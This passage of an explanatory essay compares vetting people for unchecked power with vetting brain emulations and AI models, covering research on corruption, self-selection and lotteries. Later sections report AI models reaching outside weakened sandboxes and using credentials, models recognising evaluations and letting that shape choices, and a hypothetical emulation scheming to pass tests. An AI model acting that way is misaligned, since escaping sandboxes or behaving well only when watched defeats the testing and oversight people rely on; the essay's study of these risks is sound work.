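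These studies are stronger than the laboratory experiments in one respect, because the power was real and lasted for years. But they cannot show whether an Indian minister became greedy in office or was already greedy and gained the chance to act on it. They also provide no evidence about people who would never stand for election, because they compared winners only with losing candidates.

### When other people can see

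Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of feeling powerful on generosity differed greatly depending on whether others could see the behaviour. When others could see, feeling powerful increased generosity by 0.75 standard deviations. When they could not, it seemed to reduce generosity by 0.37, though that figure could be due to chance. This is the King Lear problem again, since someone watching a newly powerful person might see her become kinder while she became more selfish in private.

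These figures are shaky. They come from only 10 results for visible behaviour and 13 for hidden behaviour. Four of the 10 appear to come from two experiments counted twice, because the group sizes and proportions of women are identical. For 5 of the 13, the published table gives an effect that lies outside its own confidence interval, so either the effect or the interval must be wrong.

Better evidence on accountability comes from Brazil, where the federal government used a lottery to choose which towns to audit. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run for re-election diverted less public money than mayors in their final term. Final-term mayors had also held office for longer, so power might have changed them, but Ferraz and Finan thought the prospect of re-election was the better explanation. If so, many first-term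 mayors behaved well because they wanted to be re-elected, an incentive they would lose in their final term.

Accountability can also weaken as people get used to abuse. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) describes an experiment in which one member of each group could punish the others. Participants generally agreed that it was wrong for this person to contribute little while forcing others to contribute more. But those who had been exposed to such behaviour by chance thought it less wrong than the others did. A ruler's subordinates might likewise stop objecting to things that would have shocked them at the start, which would weaken one of the checks on him.

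### From a few dollars to a country

The Swiss leaders' power was unchecked in that they were anonymous and their followers could not refuse, complain or retaliate. But the power lasted for minutes, the followers were strangers, and a leader could cost them at most a few dollars in one round. People who will take a dollar from a stranger in a game may still refuse to ruin someone's life, so the results could exaggerate the danger.

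Experiments could also understate how much power changes people. Over many years a ruler may lose touch with old friends, and advisers may learn not to bring bad news. If he commits a crime, he may then need to stay in power to avoid prison, a motive he did not have when he took office. An experiment lasting an hour cannot reproduce any of this. Studies of close elections capture more of it, but the winners still face courts, journalists and voters.

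### What each claim means for vetting

If power mainly reveals motives, an organisation can learn about a candidate's motives by giving him a little power and watching how he uses it. The trial should involve real discretion over other people, a real chance to profit, and as little visible supervision as possible. It would identify people who abuse power for small gains, but it would miss the leader who refuses 50 points and accepts 150, unless the trial offered as large a prize as the job. The King Lear problem would also arise if the candidate suspected a trial.

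If power alters motives, there is a second risk to add. Let *p* be the probability that the chosen person would abuse power from the start, and *c* the probability that power would later corrupt someone who would not. The total risk is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

In an earlier example, passing four independent tests reduced *p* from 10% to 0.04%. If *c* is 1%, the total risk is about 1.04%, roughly ten times the trust threshold of 0.1%. Better tests of the person's present motives would reduce only *p*, so they could not bring the total below 1%. Vetters would also need to predict how the person will respond to power, and the research on honesty, moral identity and testosterone is far too weak for that.

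Checking a cashier or an intelligence analyst again after appointment can reduce the risk from a change in motives. It can work for a mayor too, if voters or a court can still remove her. A later test might show that a ruler with unchecked power had changed, but nobody would be able to act on the result in time.

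## Are people who seek power less trustworthy than others?

In the Swiss experiments on power, Bendahan and colleagues picked the leaders at random. But presidents, police chiefs and chief executives have nearly always sought their posts, and people who want a post may differ from those who don't. Researchers call this self-selection. Because of it, a figure for the general population can badly mislead anyone choosing among applicants.

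Suppose 1% of adults would abuse a certain post. If they are five times as likely as other people to apply for it, they make up nearly 5% of applicants. If they are only a fifth as likely to apply, they make up about 0.2%. Researchers have found both kinds of self-selection.

### Cheating at dice

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. As in the experiments on honesty-humility, they inferred cheating from results well above what chance would produce. About 34% of the students reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest people would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

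To test whether the game predicted conduct at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance had been checked at random over two years. Nurses with above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. The difference is small, but random checks catch careful absentees as well as careless ones, so this is better evidence than most research on integrity tests offers.

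The pattern reversed in Denmark. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these fields hold many Danish state jobs, and at the time they included all of the state's deputy secretaries. In each of 40 online rounds, the students thought of a number from one to six, saw a die roll on the screen, and then reported which number they had thought of. Reporting a number that matched the roll earned an extra 2 kroner, about 33 cents.

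An honest player guesses right one time in six, or about 6.7 times in 40 rounds. If a student cheats in a share θ of the rounds and reports a win each time, the expected share of wins is 1/6 + (5/6)θ. Solving for θ gives an estimate of how often a student who reported Y wins had cheated:

θ = (6/5)(Y/40 − 1/6).

On average, the students cheated 42% of the time. Between 14% and 17% almost never cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated nearly every time. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this difference came from the most honest students. Of those who almost never cheated, 53% preferred public service, compared with about 35% of those who cheated at least half the time.

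Only 29% of the invited students took part, though adjusting for this did not change the result. Barfort and colleagues also traced the first jobs of 155 students. The gap in cheating between those who entered public service and the rest was about the same size, but with so few people it could have been due to chance.

### Why India and Denmark differ

Pay is one likely reason. Danish graduates start on about 5,000 kroner ($833) less a month in the public sector than in the private sector, whereas many developing countries pay officials more than private employers do. Students who cared a lot about wages cheated more and were less interested in public service. Students who gave more of a small cash gift to charity cheated less and were more interested in public service. These two measures accounted for about 30% of the gap in cheating.

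Barfort and colleagues then asked the students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at various rates of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public job had cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private job. This difference in cheating narrowed as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimates are imprecise where the two jobs' pay differs widely, but the results suggest that high enough public pay could produce something like the Indian pattern in Denmark.

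It doesn't follow that governments should pay badly. Hanna and Wang cite field experiments in which changes to recruitment attracted more capable applicants who were no less public-spirited, though the experiments did not measure honesty.

Existing corruption may also matter, because an office where officials take bribes gives dishonest students more reason to join and honest students more reason to stay away. Corruption would then sustain itself through recruitment. This could explain why, in India, students who behaved more generously in an experiment were less likely to want government jobs, the opposite of the Danish result. However, neither study varied the level of corruption, and the two countries differ in many other ways. A smaller study of 74 students in India also linked cheating to a preference for public work, but a study of 60 students in Indonesia found no link between taking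 part in bribery in a game and wanting a government job.

Both explanations give reason to worry about who seeks unchecked power. A ruler's official salary hardly matters if he can take money from the treasury, so for people who want money, the post should be even more attractive than a well-paid government job. It also offers rewards such as revenge and the chance to remake a country, and no dice game measures how much people want those.

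### Who becomes a politician

Most of these students would have become administrators with fairly little power. Sweden has much better data on people who run for office. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the records of more than 200,000 candidates between 1982 and 2010 to tax, education and family registers covering the whole population. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had results from military enlistment, when nearly all took an intelligence test at about 18. Psychologists interviewed those with average or better scores to judge their potential as leaders.

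Politicians scored higher than the population on both measures, and the gap grew with the importance of the office. The average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the mean on the intelligence test, or higher than about 75% of men. The average member of parliament scored higher than about 80%. Mayors scored the same as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees, though they earned much less.

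Family privilege, which could produce both high scores and political careers, seems unlikely to fully explain these results. Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, and that gap was at least 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The fathers of local councillors had earned almost exactly what other men of their generation earned. Politicians were less representative in other ways. Under 30% of mayors were women, and under 3% were born abroad.

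So political office does not necessarily attract the incompetent or the privileged. But Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure honesty, and the leadership interview assessed qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability, which a dishonest person could also have. Sweden may also be an unusually favourable case. Most of its councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only small payments for attending meetings, so the role has little appeal for people motivated by money.

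### Are leaders psychopaths?

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. It examined these tendencies, a mixture of boldness, impulsiveness and lack of empathy, in people without a diagnosis. The link with becoming a leader held for men but hardly at all for women. These findings are much less worrying than newspaper reports that one chief executive in five is a psychopath.

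The link also depends on what counts as leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies held more leadership positions, but were not more likely to be seen by colleagues as informal leaders. Such people may be better at getting appointed than at winning over those who work with them. Similarly, *Narcissism and Leadership* reports that narcissists, who have an inflated sense of their own importance, are more likely to become leaders because they are outgoing, but are no more effective than others.

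A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. Suppose psychopathic tendencies have a correlation of 0.1 with rising to the top, both are normally distributed, and 1% of people become leaders. The most psychopathic 1% of the population would then make up about 1.9% of leaders, nearly twice their share of the population.

The research also describes unpleasant managers better than dangerous rulers. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* points out that most studies of dark traits at work rely on a single self-report survey. A manipulative person who wants to look good has a strong incentive to answer dishonestly.

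### A few malevolent people

Rare extreme cases may matter more than average effects. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that a very small number of people can do enormous harm if they gain power. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who in their view combined narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain). They think such people often rise because they crave power and pursue it ruthlessly, and that advanced technology could let one of them do even more damage or rule permanently.

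Historians can't give personality tests to past leaders who committed atrocities, and people tend to judge those leaders' characters more harshly because of what they did. Wars, revolutions and ideologies also helped to cause the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept all this and describe much of their evidence as fairly weak. They argue that character still matters because some people with nearly as much power used it far better, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who inherited the Soviet system that Stalin had ruled. Even if character explains only part of the difference, the harm is so large that keeping people like Stalin out of power would be worth a lot of effort.

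Some researchers doubt that existing tests could identify dangerous people before they gain power. Much of what psychologists know about psychopaths comes from prisoners, who tend to be impulsive and got caught. The standard checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals alongside cruelty and lack of guilt. A cruel person with good self-control would therefore score lower than an equally cruel person without it, though the self-controlled person is probably more dangerous.

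Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to cheat. They suggest interviewing former associates, hiring private investigators, and perhaps scanning candidates' brains for signs of pleasure when they see others in pain. They argue that if the public trusted such a test, it could turn private suspicions about a candidate into common knowledge.

### Sincere fanatics

Althaus has since become worried about ideological fanatics too. A fanatic is certain of his beliefs, regards those who reject them as enemies, and will use violence to make them prevail. He may also be kind to his friends, live modestly and want nothing for himself. *What is malevolence?* notes that people with dark traits can still have moral convictions, and a fanatic need not have dark traits. He could pass an integrity test and resist cheating for money in a dice game. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction,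 would have been hard to catch with a test for greed.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. Fanatics have trouble building broad coalitions and often reason badly, but they have devoted followers and will do things that others won't.

In one way a fanatic is easier to judge than a schemer, because he may announce his aims. Hitler set out many of his in *Mein Kampf* years before he became chancellor. An honesty test would only have confirmed that he meant what he wrote. The people who gave him power needed to take it seriously and object to it, but some of them shared his aims.

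Any test for fanaticism would also depend on who defined it. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology pointed out that the United States supported the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, while presenting itself as a champion of freedom. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be right, but the American officials responsible would presumably have passed any test for fanaticism their own government set.

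### Who would run the test?

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a government could use tests for malevolence to disqualify its opponents. An independent commission would be safer, but people who seek power would want to serve on a body that decides who may run for president, so somebody would have to vet the commissioners too. Iran's Guardian Council, which decides who may stand for president, has barred many reformists.

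A company's board has a clearer right to test the people it appoints, but it may not want to, because a ruthless chief executive can be good for profits, at least for a while. Some voters like a ruthless leader too. A test also wouldn't stop people who take power by force.

An ambitious candidate could prepare for a questionnaire or an integrity test, and could spend years charming anyone who might later be interviewed about him. The dice game would stop working once applicants knew that employers were using it, because they would report their rolls honestly. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but they are still unproven, and a candidate would be right to refuse one for that reason. To develop them, researchers would need to study successful, undiagnosed malevolent people, whom nobody knows how to find.

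Even a good test would leave a lot of risk. If 1% of candidates are malevolent and the test catches 80% of them, about 0.2% of those who pass would still be malevolent, twice the trust threshold of 0.1%. Most people the test flagged would probably be innocent, because malevolent people, like spies, are rare.

Landay told Iowa State University (2018) that before promoting a manager, organisations should consult the manager's peers, subordinates and supervisors instead of relying on financial results. The researchers also noted that victims of an abusive boss often find another job rather than complain, which is another reason to interview former subordinates in confidence.

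### Choosing by lot

Choosing leaders at random would remove self-selection. Althaus and Baumann note that people picked this way are as likely to be malevolent as the population at large, and nobody can scheme to win a fair lottery. A lottery helps only if the people who want the post are worse than average. Among the Copenhagen students, the average rate of cheating was 36% for those who wanted to work in public administration, and a lottery would have raised it to 42%. In Bangalore, a lottery would probably have made the pool a little more honest.

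A lottery would also give up the competence that Swedish elections seem to select for. Men picked at random would average a middling score on the intelligence test, well below the typical mayor. Inexperienced leaders might then depend on advisers and officials who had applied for their jobs, so people who sought power would still hold some of it. If people could decline the post and only the keenest accepted, the leaders themselves would be self-selected.

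Accountability would suffer too, because someone chosen by lot for a single term, like the Brazilian mayors in their final term, has no election to win. Ordinary people can't be relied on to behave well without that incentive. The Swiss leaders got their power by chance, and most of those who faced the greatest temptation gave in to it.

Lotteries work much better for filling an assembly than for choosing one ruler. If 1% of people are malevolent, a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of being malevolent, which is ten times the trust threshold. An assembly of 100 picked the same way has about a 63% chance of including at least one malevolent person, but almost no chance of a malevolent majority. Ancient Athens elected its generals but filled most of its offices by lot, usually with boards of several citizens who served for a year and then had to account for their conduct.

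## Would a digital copy of a person be easier to vet?

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain and building a computer model faithful enough to think and act as that person would. Such emulations are still hypothetical, but some writers on AI risk think they could be safer than AI systems built from scratch, partly because people could choose whose mind to copy and then test the copy far more thoroughly than any living candidate. For example, a tester could restart a copy of a ruler from her first morning in office, offer it a bigger bribe, and see whether it accepts this time, which is impossible with the ruler herself.

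### The case for copying someone known

An emulation would start with the motives of the person it copied, whereas the developers of an AI system have to create its motives by training and may not get the ones they wanted. Anna Salamon made this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. She called emulations "a relatively known quantity", but also showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the drawbacks of human motives.

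Copying would also make it worthwhile to vet one person at enormous expense. With emulation, a government that needs 10,000 trustworthy officials could spend ten years investigating one candidate and then run 10,000 copies, instead of having to find 10,000 trustworthy people. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman describes the ideal as copies of people chosen for their stability, loyalties and ethics.

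The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more doubtful in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought none of three supposed advantages of emulations was certain: that we would understand them better than AI, that they would inherit human motives, and that they would bring a slower transition to superhuman machines. He also worried that emulation research might first produce a brain-inspired AI with neither a human's motives nor a design that anyone understood.

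The economist Robin Hanson expects market forces to determine who is copied. In his book *The Age of Em*, a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, are the source of all the minds in an economy of digital copies, or emulations. Most of these people are among the most productive alive, and each may have billions of copies, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Hanson's page for the book says these emulations reject many of the values we hold dear. Productive people are not necessarily safe to trust with power, so the case for emulation depends on someone being able to insist on choosing people for their ethics instead.

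### Testing the same mind again and again

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggested using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software to find out where an emulation's loyalties lie.

Suppose testers save the state of an emulated person, start a copy from it, and put the copy in charge of a simulated charity's bank account. They record what she does and then stop the copy. The next copy starts from the same saved state, so she remembers nothing of the first trial and cannot learn from it what the testers want to see. The testers change only one detail between trials, such as the amount of money within her reach.

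A living candidate can face her first great temptation only once. Testers could tempt fresh copies of her with larger and larger sums, from $1,000 to $1 billion, to find the amount, if any, at which she starts to steal. They could then hold the sum constant and vary the chance of getting caught or the number of people who would suffer.

Restarts could also help settle whether power changes motives or only reveals them. In the Swiss experiments, leaders who gained power also gained a bigger prize for misusing it, which made the two explanations hard to separate. Testers could give one copy a year of power and another a year of ordinary work, then offer both the same prize. They could also let many copies rule a simulated country for ten years, count how many became corrupt, and appoint a copy from the state they saved before the test. This would give them an estimate of how likely power is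 to corrupt that person, which no test of a living candidate can provide.

After the tests, they would keep only a version that had passed. Shulman adds that each working copy could agree to be deleted after a short time, before experience changed its values, and replaced by a fresh copy of the saved state. He imagines two hostile countries using teams of such copies to check that neither is breaking a treaty. The inspectors would regularly return to their saved states and forget any military secrets they had seen, which would help protect their hosts even if an inspector wanted to betray them.

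### What 3,000 clean trials would show

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a betrayal would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Nobody can hold unchecked power 3,000 times, but 3,000 digital copies of one person could each be tested in a simulation of holding it, all at once if there were enough computers. If none of them betrayed their trust, the person would in theory meet even a trust threshold of 0.1%.

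The trials would have to differ, however. Software that restarts from the same state and receives the same inputs may do exactly the same thing each time, and 3,000 identical runs are no more informative than one. If the testers vary the situation, the 0.1% limit applies only to situations like the ones they thought to include.

The emulation may also suspect that it is being tested. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma. She poses the King Lear problem, because good behaviour could get her released from a secure laboratory whatever her aims. The company in the story therefore tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies.

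Such tricks would not have to work often. Suppose Emma would betray her makers whenever she felt sure her power was real. If 1% of the trials convinced her, her chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a betrayal would be less than one in a trillion. If one trial in 1,000 convinced her, the chance would be about 5%, and if one in 10,000 did, it would be about 74%.

But this calculation treats each trial as a separate chance to fool her. Copies that start from the same state will tend to notice the same flaws in a simulation. Emma could also become suspicious without noticing any flaw. If she knows that her makers run 3,000 tests for every real appointment and she wakes up in a palace, she should put the chance that it is real at about 1 in 3,001. Running more tests would give her more reason to behave well in each of them.

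Suppose the testers initially think there is a 1% chance that Emma is a patient schemer whom no simulation will fool. Such a schemer would pass every time, so after 3,000 clean trials the chance would still be at least 1%, ten times the threshold.

Emma's doubts might also keep her honest after her appointment. Bradley and Saad note that developers could deliberately leave an emulation unsure whether she was still in training. But this would work only until she had enough evidence that her power was real.

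Real power is also hard to simulate. A simulated bank account is easy to make convincing, but a simulated country needs ministers who flatter the person being tested, rivals who plot against them, and old friends who drift away over many years. Playing those parts convincingly might require more emulations.

Observing an emulation's software directly could help researchers vet it without relying on its behaviour. They could record every simulated neuron and replay the same moment with one small change, which they cannot do with a living person in a brain scanner. Even with a complete record, they would still have to work out which patterns of activity amount to an intention to betray someone.

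### One mind in every post

Suppose a coup needs the help of ten army commanders, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing. If they are different people who decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is one in ten billion. If they are copies of one person who get the same request in the same circumstances, that chance could be close to 10%. Any flaw the tests missed would be in every copy.

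Shulman argued that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, civil service and police force, with enough left over to watch every other resident. He thought they could use that power either to protect a liberal democratic constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state.

Repeated testing may therefore reduce the probability of betrayal while copying increases the harm a betrayal would do. If filling every post with one mind raises the worst loss from 1,000 times the gain to 10,000 times, the trust threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. By the rule of three, the testers would then need 30,000 trials without a betrayal.

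The copy put to work would also have to stay like the one that passed vetting. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma's performance drops drastically if she experiences more than a hundred years without a reset. Her values might change much sooner. Frequent resets would prevent this but would erase what she had learned. If she were a ruler and was reset every day, she would depend on whoever wrote her notes about the previous days.

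Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what a task requires. But the testers would have to repeat the vetting, because the new state would belong to a slightly different person. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive, and that short-lived copies of one mind would do worse than copies that had adapted to different jobs. He also thought that making minds more loyal might make them less mentally agile. In his view, property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same cooperation at lower cost.

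Editing an emulation to make it cleverer would cause a larger version of the same problem. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast", so 3,000 clean trials of the original might be very weak evidence about the edited version.

### Damaged copies could come first

The case for emulation assumes a faithful copy of a well-chosen person. Shulman warned that less faithful copies might be useful earlier. The first emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, whom developers had gradually altered to make them more productive. A company or state that waited for trustworthy copies could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't, so a longer wait would make it more likely that someone would use untrustworthy copies.

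Shulman proposed having the untrustworthy emulations work on developing faithful ones, under human supervision so that they could not escape or sabotage the project. He thought this could speed up the research a lot, though the need for human supervisors would slow it down. The project's safety would also depend on those supervisors before there was any trustworthy emulation to help them.

### Is it wrong to test someone this way?

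If a faithful emulation is conscious, it experiences every trial it is put through. Bradley and Saad list ten ways Emma's makers plausibly wrong her: they create her for their own purposes, destroy copies of her, make her suffer, deceive her, brainwash her, watch her constantly, exploit her labour, confine her, stunt her abilities and deny her any political say. To see whether she would stay loyal when miserable, her makers put her through betrayal and bereavement. In the story, testing takes about 10 million subjective years before her first limited release and about 10 billion more before she goes on general sale.

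Emma's makers might reply that her life is good on the whole, and that they would never have created her without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that giving someone pleasure does not generally cancel a wrong done to them. A pleasant life for one copy also cannot make up for the suffering of another copy that no longer exists.

A volunteer could consent to all of this before the scan, which seems a more promising answer, but every copy would then remember agreeing and have good reason to suspect that whatever happened next was a test. Erasing the memory would make the trials more convincing but would be another deception. The copies that suffered might also reasonably object that agreeing to a plan is different from living through it.

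Volunteers would be self-selected too. Current methods of mapping a brain in enough detail destroy it, so the first candidates would have to be dying, or willing to die for the chance that a copy of them would hold power. Some would be generous, but a fanatic might be among the first to apply.

### How close is the technology?

To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity, map its wiring and combine both in a computer model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twenty years of progress and estimated that fewer than 500 people worked directly on the problem. Nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a tiny worm's neurons. The table shows how much of the wiring researchers had mapped.

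| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | Largest sample: 1 cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | Largest sample: about 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Full emulations of fruit flies and young zebrafish could be three to eight years away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the date could be off by 20 to 50 years.

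In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed. But the team had to guess how the neurons were connected, using an MRI scan of one researcher's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells.

Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people instead of copying one. That would remove the main reason for trusting them, because a composite would have no career for an investigator to check and no former subordinates to interview.

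According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment, most existing brain models leave out the way connections between neurons change with experience. Without these changes, a human emulation could not form new memories and might act plausibly for only seconds or minutes, too short for most tests of character. If researchers added rules for learning but got them slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with a recognisable personality but different emotions and habits. Friends could say whether the copy seemed right, but nobody could test it against the original, because the scan would have destroyed the original's brain.

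The same assessment concludes that emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. Even with AGI's help, researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to check the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Most of this work has to happen in sequence, so it would take 7 to 20 months if nothing went badly wrong, and probably longer.

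Each emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running 3,000 eight-hour trials would therefore cost between $480 million and $1.9 billion. A government might pay that to vet someone who was going to run the country. But letting a single copy rule a simulated country for ten years would cost between $1.8 billion and $7 billion, and the testers would need many such runs to estimate how often power corrupted her.

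High speed was part of the original appeal. Salamon imagined a country with a four-year lead over its rivals running emulations at a thousand times human speed, which would give the emulations 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. The maximum forecast in the 2026 assessment is about five times human speed, at which the same lead would give them twenty subjective years.

### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

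Salamon's plan requires emulation to come first, and she was unsure that anyone could arrange this. She said emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute. All three would also speed up the development of brain-like AI.

Critics of emulation research think it is harmful because researchers will have to learn how parts of a brain learn and plan long before they can copy a whole person. AI developers could use that knowledge without waiting for researchers to understand the rest of the brain, including whatever makes a person kind or loyal. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed, but thought mapping the connections in whole brains would do more good than harm.

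With the amounts of money involved, both the harm and the benefit would probably be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The spending would also do very little to speed up emulation, because AI could later redo most of the work much faster.

### Imitating a person without scanning a brain

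A 2025 proposal would avoid most of the neuroscience. Researchers would record what a trusted person does in many situations and train an AI system to predict it, a method called imitation learning. If the predictions became good enough, the system could act in the person's place, and researchers could restart and test it as they would an emulation.

Recordings of brain activity would make the person's choices easier to predict. But a system given fresh recordings might only detect a decision the person had already made, so the researchers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. The system would then have to model how the person thinks. They would also train it from scratch instead of starting with a large existing model, hoping it would not start out much smarter than the person it was copying.

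The main objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. He compares a system that predicts human behaviour to an alien actress. To play a person convincingly, she has to understand them very well, but she need not share any of their motives. She could perform perfectly in every rehearsal and still stop acting when she saw a reason to. Defenders of the proposal reply that with enough brain data, the easiest way to predict a person may be to simulate their thinking, leaving less need for a separate actress. They accept that nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would keep thinking like the person in unfamiliar situations.

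The recordings would come from someone who had colleagues, lived under the law and knew that researchers were recording everything. If they contained no example of what the person does without those constraints, the system's prediction of how the person would use unchecked power would be a guess.

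## Is choosing a trustworthy person easier than aligning an AI?

Human emulations are probably decades away, but companies and governments already give AI models work they used to reserve for trusted employees. Before relying on a model, they need some confidence that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users intend. A board hiring a chief executive has to choose among people who already have motives. AI developers can try to create the motives they want, but they know much less about the kind of mind they are working with.

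Choosing a trustworthy person is still easier than aligning an AI when the job carries limited power. If the power is unchecked, no current method for either task could show that the risk of betrayal is below 0.1%. AI developers have better tools for investigating that risk, but repeated testing, one of the most useful, becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

### Knowing what kind of mind it is

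The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that he can be quite confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one, because he knows his friend well and knows a lot about people in general. Employers also rely on general knowledge of people when they hire a stranger. For some jobs they have a rough base rate as well. For example, about 1 in 100,000 Americans with security clearances become known spies over 20 years.

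This background knowledge is less useful for judging an AI model. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so a frank and friendly manner may reflect only that training. Models also fail in ways that people don't. An image classifier that recognises cats about as well as a person does may still get one wrong after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

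Developers partly make up for this by studying earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive, partly because of experience with earlier models. That experience provides a kind of base rate, but it comes from only a few models, and newer ones can do things the earlier ones could not.

Knowledge of people also becomes less reliable as they gain power. Nearly everything Carlsmith knows about his friend comes from a life among neighbours, police and courts. It is good evidence that the friend won't commit murder, but much weaker evidence of how he would run a country that could not remove him.

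### Running the tests

AI models already exist, and testers can restart them and repeat a trial thousands of times, as they could with an emulation. Carlsmith notes that controlled experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by law and ethics. He thinks AI models will soon go through far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in the most sensitive jobs. He argues that it may then not be very hard to reach a point where we trust an AI of roughly human ability more than we would trust a person to refuse a chance to take over the world.

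But we may trust an AI more than a person and still not know enough to safely expose it to such a chance, which is the standard Carlsmith says matters. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test a model where misbehaviour can do little damage, then rely on it where one failure could be catastrophic. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model that is good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer safe ones for testing.

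Sandbox tests provide this kind of evidence. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and placed something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

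Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did much better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. It used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The newer model's rate is still 31 times a trust threshold of 0.1%. However, the scenarios were designed to be tempting, and borrowing a password to finish a task is much less serious than seizing power.

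### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). King Lear's test of his daughters had the same problem, because they knew they were being tested.

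The remaining 4% may not be enough for testers to rely on. If the model had no suspicion in those cases, and misbehaved whenever it had none, it would have only a 1.7% chance of passing 100 independent tests. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and, as with emulations, the tests would not really be independent.

A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often models do act on it. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus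 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

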